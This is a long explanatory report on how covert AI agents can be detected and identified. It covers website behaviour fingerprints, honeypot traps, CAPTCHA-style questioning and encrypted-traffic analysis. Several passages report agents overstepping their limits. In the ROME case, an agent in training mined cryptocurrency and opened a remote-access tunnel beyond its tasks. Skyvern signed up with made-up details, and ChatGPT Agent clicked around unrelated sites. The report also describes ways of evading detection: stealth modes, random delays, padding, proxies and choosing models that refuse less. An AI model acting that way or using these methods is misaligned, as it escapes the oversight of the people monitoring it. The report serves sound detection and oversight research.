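In the study, seven agents each made 1,000 visits spread over three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, which gave 546 human sessions. Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, to attribute each visit to a specific agent or to a person.

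They scored it with F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the sessions given a label that deserve it. Recall (R) is the share of the sessions deserving a label that get it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If there are 100 real Skyvern sessions and the classifier labels 100 sessions as Skyvern, 80 of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is lower than their ordinary average when the two differ. A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.67, compared with an average of 0.75.

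The F1 score, averaged over the agents and people, was 0.82 with browser features, 0.9994 with behaviour, and 1 with both. Browser features did worse mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac.

When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 from behaviour alone fell sharply, to between 0.63 and 0.80. These scores are probably a better guide to how the classifier would do on a real website, which will not look like any of the three tasks. Adding the browser features brought F1 back above 0.93, but that may overstate how well the method works. Each agent used the same few computers for all three tasks, so the classifier could do well partly by recognising the computers.

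The human sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. Wang and colleagues kept a fifth of the data for testing, which would be about 109 human sessions. Even if the true rate of false alarms were 2.7%, a test of that size would have about a 5% chance of showing none. On a site with 1,000 human visits for every agent visit, that rate would produce 27 wrong flags for each correct one. The students were also a narrow group, unlikely to include many people who type with one finger or use a screen reader.

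Wang and colleagues also tested their agents against Cloudflare's free bot controls. Six of the seven finished all three tasks. Manus failed to get through, probably because it identifies itself. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a product launched since then, Precursor, which runs continuously in the visitor's browser to catch bots that look normal from network signals alone. The FP-Agent test therefore does not show how well Precursor works.

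### Which agents got past the defences

Fayolle and colleagues put a different defence, or combination of defences, on each of nine of their ten honeysites. An agent passed if it submitted a form containing a code that the page generated anew for each visit.

The weakest defences were a robots.txt file, which asks bots to stay away, and a filter on the names visitors give in their headers. These stopped only scrapy, a scraper that obeys robots.txt by default. Anubis, which makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page loads, stopped all three scrapers but nothing that used a real browser. A CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block bots) from the company Prosopo stopped every scripted browser and most agents, but OpenClaw, ChatGPT Agent and one version of Claude for Chrome solved it.

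OpenClaw passed every defence, as did Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.5, Claude for Chrome failed on the Prosopo CAPTCHA. Some of the failures in the study were refusals. Claude for Chrome declined to solve this CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, citing its safety guidelines, and the researchers counted the agent as blocked. The operator of a covert program could choose a model that is less likely to refuse. Every model version named in the study dates from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably do better.

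Several agents offer "stealth" settings, but these often made the agents easier to detect. Browser Use's stealth mode failed Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's free bot controls, though its ordinary cloud version had passed both. One likely reason is that 98% of the stealth visits came from data-centre addresses, compared with 2% of the ordinary ones. Crawl4AI's stealth mode produced header combinations that real browsers rarely have. However, another of Crawl4AI's hidden modes passed a combination of Cloudflare defences that had stopped the ordinary version.

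These were ready-made settings, and an operator might disguise an agent more carefully. Wang and colleagues tested agents with their default settings and warned that more humanlike settings, which the operator of an undeclared program would have an obvious reason to use, would weaken their method. Neither FP-Agent nor the honeysite study included an undeclared program, so their accuracy figures apply to commercial and open-source agents that the researchers ran themselves.

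### Vendors' claims and the sites that block nothing

Companies that sell detection software say they can already catch disguised agents. Resemble AI says its new product identified at least 98.8% of them, while six widely used tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% (Rijo, 2026, *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*). The company did not publish how many sessions it tested, which agents it used or how often its product mistakes people for agents. Without that last figure, the 98.8% means very little, since a product that flagged every visitor would score 100%. Another vendor, cside, similarly claims in *Best AI Agent Detection Tools for Web Applications* (2026) that traditional tools failed in 81 of 100 test scenarios. Older tools plausibly do miss many agents, since Cloudflare's free controls missed six of the seven in the FP-Agent study.

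Most popular websites seem to do little to stop bots. DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026) reports that, of more than 20,000 popular websites tested with ten kinds of bot, 65.3% stopped none and only 2.4% stopped all ten. The share that stopped none had been 61.2% in 2025. The share that stopped every bot had been 8.4% in 2024 and 2.8% in 2025, but the 2026 test added harder bots, so the decline may not be real.

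DataDome sells bot protection and benefits from alarming numbers. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that the test covered only homepages. A shop may reasonably let anything load its homepage and check visitors only at the login and payment pages.

How well a site keeps records matters more to an investigator than whether it blocks agents. A site that lets an agent through may still have the agent's IP address and headers in an ordinary server log. It will have typing and mouse data only if someone installed a script to collect them, and a site with no bot protection probably has no such script.

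### Traps that only a language model would fall for

A site can actively test whether a visitor is an AI agent. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tested hackers this way for Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. They ran deliberately vulnerable servers and planted instructions in the text an intruder would see after connecting. One instruction mentioned a secret command that required the name of the first US president. A scripted bot would ignore this, but a language model might well type "Washington".

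A human hacker could also answer the message, so Reworr and Volkov timed the replies. In their own trials, agents using the model GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, which is too fast for a person to read the message and type an answer. Most scripted bots are just as fast, so a quick reply suggests an AI agent only if it also answers the message sensibly.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of them from potential AI agents. One intruder followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. By December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16.6 million interactions, 14 potential agents (still fewer than one per million interactions) and three agents that had passed both tests.

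These counts are best read as a minimum. They leave out any agent that ignored the planted text, and the servers received only a small part of the world's hacking attempts. The time limit is probably less reliable now, because a newer model that reasons for several seconds before each command would look like a person. There is little other data to check the counts against. In a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that knowledge of how malicious agents behave is "almost entirely lacking". They want people who already run honeypots to start collecting data on agents.

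Survey researchers have a similar problem with agents that fill in questionnaires. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) suggests adding questions that are in the page's code but invisible on the screen, then flagging anyone who answers them. It warns that most advanced agents already filter out suspicious-looking fields. Screen readers might also read some hidden questions aloud to blind participants, who would be wrongly flagged if they answered.

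Developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions, so newer traps don't use them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that release something valuable, such as login credentials, only after the visitor does something that helps reveal what it is. For example, a service might require a written explanation of a software change, and the wording can also help identify the model. An agent can't get past this by ignoring suspicious text, because writing the explanation looks like part of its task.

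All of these traps work only if the agent visits them. Fake servers attract hackers, but an undeclared agent that messages a lender's late payers would have no reason to visit one.

### Signs of a model making decisions

Most of the markers in the laboratory studies show that software is operating a browser, but not that a language model is controlling it. FP-Agent's data contained no scripted bots. A Playwright script with a 10-millisecond gap between keys would type much like Skyvern, and its pointer could jump to the target in the same way. Wang and colleagues therefore showed how to separate seven agents from 56 students, but not from scripts. Fayolle and colleagues did include scripts, but told them apart largely by automation flags and default settings such as screen size. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) connects typing and mouse patterns to the way an agent reads the page, and found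 that Skyvern looked fairly human by those measures.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) removed features from a detector one at a time and found that it needed only the rate of mouse events and the variation in how long clicks lasted, both of which depend on the automation software. All four features meant to capture pauses were unnecessary, even though an agent does nothing on the page while its model decides what to do next and may then take several actions in a quick burst.

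This does not prove that pauses are useless. If clumsy clicking already identifies every agent, pauses can't improve detection, but they might help once an agent's clicks look human. Even then, they would be ambiguous evidence, since a script may pause while a slow page loads and a person may pause to find a credit card.

A more convincing sign is a sensible response to something a script's author could not have planned for. When the Prosopo CAPTCHA stopped Skyvern, it sometimes went to Prosopo's own website and tried to open an account with made-up details. When ChatGPT Agent got stuck at one honeysite, it sometimes went to neighbouring honeysites and clicked on buttons there. The scripted browsers in the same study failed when an unexpected puzzle appeared. Improvisation makes a simple script unlikely, but a person might improvise like this too, so the best evidence is improvisation together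 with machine-like clicking or typing, which a person is unlikely to produce.

Comparing many visits may help when a single one goes too smoothly to reveal anything. In *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (Zorz, 2026), Resemble AI's chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed, recommends looking for groups of sessions that pursue the same goal. A simple script tends to repeat the same steps, while agents may take different routes to the same result. Unrelated people who want tickets for the same concert also take different routes, so an investigator would still need mechanical clues to rule them out. Even clear improvisation at one shop shows only that the agent can handle that shop. To learn whether it is a general-purpose agent, an investigator would need to link it to different kinds of work on other sites, which is impossible from a single site's logs.

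## Identifying which agent it is, and recognising an unknown one

Once a site's owner is fairly sure that a visitor is an AI agent, the next step is to identify which one. In closed-set identification, the investigator has examples of every agent that could have made the visit and chooses among them. In open-set identification, the visitor may be an agent that the investigator has never seen, so "none of these" must also be a possible answer.

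A closed-set classifier assigns every visit to one of the agents it was trained on. One trained only on Skyvern, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome will label a visit from any other agent as one of those three, perhaps with high confidence. An undeclared agent is an open-set case because nobody outside the organisation deploying it has examples labelled as coming from it. If the organisation uses a public product, a classifier may recognise the product, but only from examples of other people using it.

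### A perfect score among six agents

Closed-set identification can work very well under good conditions. *Whose Agent Are You?* studied visits by six agents, three conventional crawlers and 30 human volunteers to a website with seven test pages. Each agent and crawler made 30 visits. Its system, MARK, recorded the timing of requests, the TLS handshake, the HTTP headers and the visitor's behaviour on the page.

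MARK correctly identified every visit by an agent or a person, both with all four layers and with behaviour alone. Its average F1 score, excluding crawlers because they had no behaviour data, was 0.79 for timing alone, 0.70 for headers and 0.64 for the handshake. The agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google looked almost the same at the network level, and MARK never correctly identified Google's from its handshake or headers alone. With all the layers, F1 passed 0.6 after three requests. At that point MARK relied mostly on headers and handshakes, because the visitor had hardly interacted with the page.

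The 100% accuracy is partly due to how similar the visits were. Each agent followed the same instructions on the same pages 30 times, and the classifier learned from 29 of those runs before labelling the remaining one. Some of the differences between agents also depended on the test site, which included two tests that an ordinary shop would not have. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked a button that appeared when the pointer hovered over a panel, and the other four agents always skipped the final test. The volunteers all used the researchers' laptop, so the network layers may have recognised the laptop rather than the people.

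The researchers did not test MARK on an agent missing from its training data, or on a new version of a familiar one. Three of the six agents ran on the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini, and MARK could still tell them apart, so it was at least partly recognising the harness.

### From a trace to the name of a model

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, ran 14 language models in a single harness, Midscene.js, to find out whether a website could tell them apart. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks from four sets. Two sets contained research questions to answer on Wikipedia, and two contained shopping tasks on Amazon.

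They define a trace as a sequence of observations, actions and time gaps:

$$\tau=\{(s_t,u_t,\Delta t_t)\}_{t=1}^{T}$$

Here $s_t$ is what the agent sees at step $t$ (in this harness, a screenshot), $u_t$ is the action it takes, and $\Delta t_t$ is the time between consecutive actions. A website never receives the screenshot, so the classifier can use only the actions and the times between them. A script on the page logged each click, key press, scroll and change of page.

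The next step turns each log into a fixed list of 41 numbers, called features. One is the average gap between clicks, which is 4 seconds for an agent that clicks at 0, 3, 8 and 12 seconds. Others include the time before the first action, how much the gaps vary, how far down the page the agent scrolls, how widely its clicks are spread and the share of its key presses that are keys like Enter rather than letters.

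The best classifier was XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees. One tree might check whether the average gap is over four seconds and then whether the agent scrolled past the middle of the page. Each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Together the trees give every model a score, and the classifier picks the model with the highest score.

The highest F1 that Lugoloobi and colleagues report, 0.96, is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average over all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task set, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. The lowest score for any model was 0.45. The classifier also needed a fairly long visit. Its average F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, where a single key press counts as an event.

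Identifying the model gets harder as the number of candidates grows. On the same Wikipedia questions, F1 fell from 0.97 with two possible models to 0.78 with 14, and a real investigator would face many more than 14. The data also contained no people or scripted bots, on the assumption that an earlier check had already ruled them out.

### Why a change of harness matters so much

These scores come from testing the classifier on the same kind of visits that it had learned from. Lugoloobi and colleagues also changed one thing at a time between training and testing:

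| What changed | F1 | Random guessing | F1 after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 | – |
| The tasks, on the same site | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 | 0.71–0.81 |
| The website | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 | Not reported |
| The harness (six models only) | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 | 0.74–0.81 |

A classifier trained on traces from the Midscene.js harness was close to useless on the same models in Browser Use, and vice versa. Midscene.js gives the model only screenshots, while Browser Use also gives it the page's code, which is probably why a model scrolls and clicks differently in each. Training on traces from both harnesses solved the problem, but this required labelled traces from each.

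Some individual results were far from the averages. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the classifier scored 97% for Qwen3.5-27B when trained on that set, but under 2% when trained on the other. It had probably learned features specific to each batch of traces rather than the model's general behaviour.

Other research is mixed on how much an agent's behaviour depends on its model. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) found that one diagram of states and steps could describe four different models doing customer-service tasks, and concluded that tools, tasks and prompts seemed to matter more than the model. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that some coding-agent harnesses impose a procedure that largely determines what happens, while others leave most choices to the model. Models should be easier to recognise in the second kind of harness.

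*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) statistically removed the effects of harness and task from the records of 80 models. Of 318 features, 79 still distinguished the models consistently. Models therefore seem to have stable habits, but 48 of those 79 features describe the wording of the agent's own text, including its reasoning, and website operators see little of that text.

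Wang and colleagues used FP-Agent to tell seven browsing agents apart. Each of those agents has its own harness, so the result cannot show whether the classifier recognised the model, the harness or both.

### Random delays and retraining

Timing was the most useful evidence in the 14-model study, so Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the effect of adding random pauses between an agent's actions. The classifier's F1 fell sharply as the pauses grew longer. When they retrained it on traces with similar pauses, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where the agents clicked and which keys they pressed.

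Telling the agents to follow a standard browsing procedure produced a similar result. In a test with four models, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining. A classifier trained on a mixture of ordinary and standardised visits scored about 0.9 on both.

The researchers could retrain easily because they controlled the agents and so had labelled traces with the right pauses and instructions. An investigator would not have these for an undeclared program. The mixed training suggests a partial solution, which is to run known agents with many different settings and hope that some are close to the hidden operator's.

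An agent's timing may also change without any attempt at disguise, because the same model can run on different hardware. F1 stayed at 0.83 to 0.84 when the researchers switched between two programs for running the models, but they tested only three models and did not vary the type of chip.

### Asking the agent questions

A site can also get evidence of which agent it is dealing with by asking it questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) replaces the usual CAPTCHA with multiple-choice questions, most of which have several reasonable answers. Asked to choose a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked red in all 20 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 picked blue in all 20.

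The researchers first put each question to 25 models many times and recorded how often each model chose each option. Suppose a visitor picks an option that one model chooses 80% of the time and another chooses 10% of the time. That answer multiplies the odds of the first model against the second by eight, and further answers multiply them again. Ten questions were enough to identify the right model 99.0% of the time. (Asking a model for its name works badly. Only 20 of 250 replies gave the exact name correctly, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash always said it was GPT-4o-mini.)

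This method is much more robust to a change of harness. With 30 answers from each agent, Yan and colleagues identified seven models across four harnesses with 99.7% accuracy, probably because harnesses pass questions to the model largely unchanged. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) instead gave agents awkward strings of text to copy into a tool and observed how the agents repaired the resulting errors. They identified the model 96% of the time, but kept the harness fixed and included only six known models.

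Asking an agent questions only works while it is still visiting, so it can't help an investigator who has only logs of past visits. The operator can also notice a strange CAPTCHA and tell the agent to leave, or have something else answer it.

### Recognising that an agent is new

To test open-set identification, Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data and measured how well the classifier separated that model's traces from those of the 13 models still in the data.

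The result is an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The classifier scores each trace by how unfamiliar it looks, and AUROC is the chance that a random trace from the unknown model scores higher than a random trace from a known one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the unknown model's traces tend to look more familiar than those of the known models.

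Most models scored above about 0.60. The best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions. Seed-2.0-Lite, which scored 96% in the closed-set test, fell below 0.5 on three of the four task sets, with a low of 0.38. A classifier can learn the consistent differences that set Seed apart if its training data includes Seed's traces. Otherwise, it may attribute those traces with high confidence to a model that was in its training data.

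Even with an AUROC of 0.84, an investigator who accepted wrong flags on 5% of known traces would catch only about 41% of unknown ones, assuming the scores for both groups followed bell curves of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.60, the investigator would catch about 10%.

More active methods do better. In a test with 20 known models and five unknown ones, Yan and colleagues flagged the unknown models 89.9% of the time and correctly named the known ones 94.7% of the time. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an online service was supplying the model it advertised by giving coding agents small programming tasks. Accuracy was 91% to 99% when every model was in the reference set. With unknown models included, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on known and unknown models) was about 80%. The tester in this study also runs the harness and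 sees every command, which a website can't do.

The base rate is a problem here too. Suppose 1 in 100 agent visits comes from a model outside the reference set, and CAPTA performs as well as it did in the test. Out of 10,000 visits, it would flag about 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. It could also wrongly flag as many as 525 of the other 9,900, in which case only about 15% of the flags would be right.

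Even a trace correctly flagged as unfamiliar is more likely to come from a new product or a hobbyist's project than from an undeclared program. Developers often release new models, and anybody can write a harness.

### From the agent to its operator

Matching a trace to a known agent can identify at most the model and the harness. Yan and colleagues note that OpenClaw, one of the harnesses they tested, has more than 12.6 million downloads a month. If 100,000 operators run OpenClaw with the same model, even a perfect match can't show which of them deployed the agent.

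A match is more useful when other evidence ties the visit to an organisation. If a company has declared only a customer-service agent built on one model, but visits from its servers match a different model in a browsing harness, the match suggests that the company is running an undeclared agent.

An investigator can't identify the model or the operator from an unfamiliar trace alone, but can group similar traces and keep them, as police keep an unidentified fingerprint until they have a suspect. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a site could respond to an unfamiliar visitor by collecting more data and later adding the agent to its reference set. Somebody would still have to identify the agent before the new entry could be named.

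### What the reference data would have to contain

An investigator would need labelled traces for each plausible pair of model and harness. With 80 models and 50 harnesses, that is up to 4,000 pairs. The traces should come from the same site as the suspicious visits, or at least a very similar one, and cover a variety of tasks, instructions and delays. The investigator would also need traces of visits by people and scripted bots, and would have to keep some agents out of training to measure how often the system recognises an unknown agent as new.

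Collecting traces for one harness takes fairly little time and money. Lugoloobi and colleagues needed about three days and $2,890 in fees for the models they accessed online, and about a third of their training traces would have given nearly the same accuracy. They have published the labelled traces, which cover only two websites.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues started from a much larger collection of 345,667 public traces, but these contain agents' messages and tool calls rather than the clicks and pauses that a website would log. They also discarded runs from harnesses they could not identify, including custom-built ones, which an undeclared program might well use.

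Reference data also goes out of date quickly. The 14-model study, from May 2026, included six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of those six is among the 24 models that *Who Is Behind the Harness?* tested later that year.

The most valuable reference data would come from the suspected organisation's own agent, perhaps through an inspection or a whistleblower. The investigator could compare it directly with the unfamiliar traces on file. An agent built in-house is harder to recognise at first, but a match would be much stronger evidence of who is operating it than a match with OpenClaw, because few other operators could be running the same agent.

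## Recognising agents in encrypted network traffic

A website's logs record only what visitors did on that site. A data centre's internet provider carries all of the centre's outside connections, but encryption hides the pages and messages inside them. Researchers have therefore tried to recognise agents from traffic patterns alone. They have had good results with traffic between a person and a hosted agent, and between an agent and a rented model. A developer that runs everything in its own data centre exposes neither kind of traffic to the provider.

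### What encryption leaves visible

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks labelled with the addresses of the sender and the recipient. The network needs those addresses to deliver the packets, so encryption leaves them readable. An observer can also record when each packet passes, in which direction, and how large it is. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain that encryption barely changes the size of a message:

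$$\text{encrypted size}=\text{original size}+C$$

where $C$ is a small constant. This matters for language models because many services send a reply in pieces as the model writes it, often one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A longer token makes a slightly larger packet, and a slow one leaves a gap.

The server's name is usually visible too. The visitor's software puts it in the same unencrypted opening message that websites use for TLS fingerprints.

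Providers usually keep flow records rather than every packet. A flow record summarises a connection in one line, giving the two addresses, the times, and the number of packets and bytes. *DPMon* (2025) describes a campus network whose monitoring system produced 400 million such records, including server names, in 135 gigabytes of compressed logs. A basic record might show that a machine received two megabytes from a shop over 40 seconds, but not the size and timing of each packet, which the most accurate methods need.

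### How AgentPrint turns packets into a label

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a system built to identify which of 50 popular GPTs somebody was using. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT, and those in the study could, for example, search the web, run code or call other companies' services. Many are closer to a chatbot with a few tools than to an agent that works alone for hours.

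AgentPrint cuts each session into 1,800 equal slices, so a three-minute session has slices of a tenth of a second. For each slice $j$ and each direction $d$ (in or out), it counts the packets, $N_d(j)$, and adds up their bytes, $B_d(j)$:

$$N_d(j)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[t_i\in w_j,\ d_i=d]\qquad B_d(j)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[t_i\in w_j,\ d_i=d]\;s_i$$

Here $t_i$, $d_i$ and $s_i$ are the time, direction and size of packet $i$, and $w_j$ is the period that slice $j$ covers. The bracket equals 1 if the packet falls in that slice and goes in that direction, and 0 otherwise. If packets of 1,200, 1,200 and 300 bytes arrive during one slice, the incoming count is 3 and the incoming volume is 2,700 bytes. Two measures, two directions and 1,800 slices give 7,200 numbers per session.

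A convolutional neural network then slides small filters along these numbers. Training tunes the filters to respond to patterns that distinguish the agents. For example, an agent that makes images typically sends a short text, pauses, and then produces a large burst of data. The network scores each agent and picks the one with the highest score.

The average F1 score was 0.866 when every session came from one of the 50 known agents, and 0.848 when some came from agents missing from the training data. These scores were based on traffic to and from ChatGPT as well as other traffic from the user's browser, such as pages the agent linked to. With only the ChatGPT traffic, the scores were 0.824 and 0.812. AgentPrint also sorted sessions into five types of behaviour, such as making an image or calling an outside service. The F1 score for this is 0.924 in the paper's main text but 0.889 in an appendix.

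The drop for unfamiliar agents is probably larger in practice than the small one reported. The dataset had 7,311 sessions with known agents and only 428 with unfamiliar ones, although users had created more than 755,000 GPTs by October 2024. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that a person uses one agent at a time and that the observer can tell when a session starts.

### Where the observer has to be

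AgentPrint's observer is between the user and OpenAI, like the user's internet provider. The GPTs call their tools from OpenAI's servers, so this observer can't see the calls themselves, only how they affect the replies.

A developer running agents in its own data centre has no remote user for an outsider to watch, because its staff can start the agents over an internal network. An outsider would have to monitor the lines leaving the building, and the traffic visible there depends on how the developer has set up its systems.

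| Arrangement | What an outside network can see |
|---|---|
| A person uses an agent hosted by another company | The person's requests and the agent's replies |
| Agents in the data centre, model rented from another company | Calls to the model's provider, followed by bursts of web requests |
| Agents and model in the same data centre | Web requests only, often many at once from a hosting company's addresses |
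| The same, but with web traffic sent through proxies | Connections to the proxy service, but not to the final websites |

### Calls to a rented model

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs from the agent's side of the connection and matched it to the agents' own logs. Traffic came in bursts near the start of each step, as the agent queried its model and then used a tool. Fetching a web page produced a lookup of the site's address and then a download. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model's provider, because the agent passes the search to the provider.

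Encrypted calls to a model can reveal which model is answering. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified ten models with 97.7% accuracy from packet sizes, directions and times. The most useful clue was the pattern of bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. With 20 models, accuracy was 92%. However, this was a closed-set test, in which every model was already known to the classifier, and the researchers recorded the traffic on their own server.

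In the same study, classifiers given a single agent's traffic identified which of ten kinds of task its team was doing 66.5% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy was 83% when a classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of team, but fell to 52% when it was trained on teams with a central planner and tested on teams whose members talked directly to each other, or vice versa. This matters because an investigator would not usually know how a hidden team was organised.

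McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topic of questions from encrypted traffic. They sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering and 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering traffic. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

McDonald and Bar Or project that if only about one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, then for 17 models a classifier could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. But for Claude 3 Haiku, projected precision fell from 100% when the classifier caught 5% of the target conversations to 2.3% when it caught 10%. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would be enough to cause that drop, so the test was too small to show that any of these classifiers would be reliable on a real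 network. McDonald and Bar Or themselves recommend interpreting the projections conservatively.

McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about their findings in June 2025, and by November OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a reply. In a test on a Microsoft-hosted model, this padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, though McDonald and Bar Or thought that was probably enough to remove the practical risk for now. Sending several tokens together or adding dummy packets also helped, but the dummy packets doubled or tripled the traffic. Some other providers declined to make changes or never replied.

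An investigator would learn much more from the company that sells access to the model than from the encrypted traffic. The company has a paying customer's name and a record of how much that customer uses the model, and it may also have kept the text sent to and from the model.

### When the model is in the same building

If the developer runs its own model, the calls to it never leave the data centre. Li and colleagues tested something close to this by removing the model calls from their recordings. They then used eight classifiers to identify which of five kinds of work each agent was doing, such as answering general questions or operating an app. The classifiers were right 39% to 63% of the time, about four percentage points lower on average than with all the traffic. Always guessing the most common kind of work would be right about a third of the time.

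The web requests alone carry some information about an agent's work. But every run in the study came from an agent, so the results cannot show whether a classifier could tell agents from people or scripted bots.

Agents may be hard to recognise from their behaviour alone. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe a tool they built to find unapproved agents on company computers. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. A software installer, for instance, contacts a remote server and then runs a series of commands, as an agent does. In their small test, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Their own tool flagged none, mainly because it also checked whether the remote service was a known AI provider. An observer on an outside network can't make that check when the model is in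 the same building as the agents.

Parallel sessions also make agents harder to recognise. The runs in ANT averaged about 89 connections each, and Li and colleagues kept every run on its own virtual network so that they knew which connections belonged together. If a data centre runs 100 agents behind one address and each uses the network a tenth of the time, about ten are active at any moment, so traffic from other agents fills the pauses while one agent waits for its model's output.

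An outsider could still notice a hosting address that opens many sessions at once on unrelated sites, but search crawlers and price-comparison services do this too. Logins and form submissions would be stronger evidence of an agent, but encryption hides them from anyone observing the network. The provider's records are probably most useful for identifying which websites to ask for logs. Those logs may contain typing and clicking data that can't be seen in the network traffic.

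### The alert that exposed ROME

Outgoing traffic exposed unexpected behaviour by an agent at Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on the company's ROME model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The flagged activity included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. When the violations kept recurring at irregular times, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs and found that the timestamps matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used the servers' chips for cryptocurrency mining and, in one case, had opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside address, although neither was part of any task it had been given.

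Alibaba's cloud business raised the alert, and the company's researchers explained it. An independent provider might have noticed the same traffic, but criminals also put mining software on hacked servers, so the provider would have had little reason to suspect an AI agent. As with the credentials in the Hugging Face case, somebody had to compare two sets of records, and here the second set was private.

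Mining and network probing are also unusually easy to see from outside. Li and colleagues tested 13 methods on 209 runs, 20 of them malicious. Four methods detected nearly all the attacks on websites but none of the runs in which agents wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Another method detected only 3 of the 20 malicious runs but was 90.4% accurate overall, the same accuracy as labelling every run harmless.

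### Detection at an internet provider

Agents are harder to recognise on a provider's network than in these laboratories. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) describes a scheme in which agent traffic carries a marker that entitles it to faster handling, and routers check whether the traffic's behaviour fits the marker. Under simulated network delay, one of the scheme's timing features no longer distinguished agents from people. The scheme is also designed to catch traffic that falsely claims to come from an agent, but an undeclared agent would leave the marker off.

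The same paper cites a 2026 analysis by Cisco, a maker of network equipment, which found that calls to AI models differ from ordinary web traffic in duration, rate and direction. These differences could help a provider find customers who rent a model, but not those who run one in-house.

Many large networks also base their flow records on a sample of packets. The runs in ANT averaged about 33 megabytes, or roughly 33,000 packets of 1,000 bytes. A router that samples 1 packet in 1,000 would capture about 33 of them, so most of a typical run's 89 connections would leave no record. Large downloads would still show up, but almost all of AgentPrint's 1,800 slices would be empty.

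### Shared addresses, hidden names and proxies

An IP address often doesn't identify the service behind it, because content delivery networks and cloud companies use the same addresses for many customers. Canale and Soulis's tool could recognise a model provider behind a shared address only while the lookup of the provider's name stayed in the computer's cache, which was one to five minutes. An observer on an outside network can instead read the name from the connection's opening message, unless the two sides use Encrypted Client Hello, a newer TLS extension that hides it. The observer may then learn only which delivery network the site uses. Even a visible name can mislead, since a relay can offer a model under an unrelated domain.

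Residential proxies, which pass traffic through household connections, split the evidence between two networks. The data centre's provider sees connections to the proxy service, and the household's provider sees visits to websites. Linking the two would require records from both providers, with timestamps accurate enough to match them. Commercial agents such as Skyvern also use household connections, so finding a residential proxy is weak evidence of a covert program.

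Padding is more useful on some links than others because a developer can pad the calls to its own model but doesn't control the size of the pages that ordinary websites send back. The developer could send everything through a padded tunnel. This would add traffic, but the provider would see a large encrypted tunnel and could tell little about its contents.

### The cost of watching everyone

Zhang and colleagues presented AgentPrint as a threat to privacy, and monitoring traffic for hidden agents could harm ordinary users in the same way. They asked 49 people which GPTs they would use at work, then tried to infer each person's occupation from the answers, allowing for AgentPrint's typical error rate. The correct occupational group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. Use of other GPTs could reveal a person's illness or religion.

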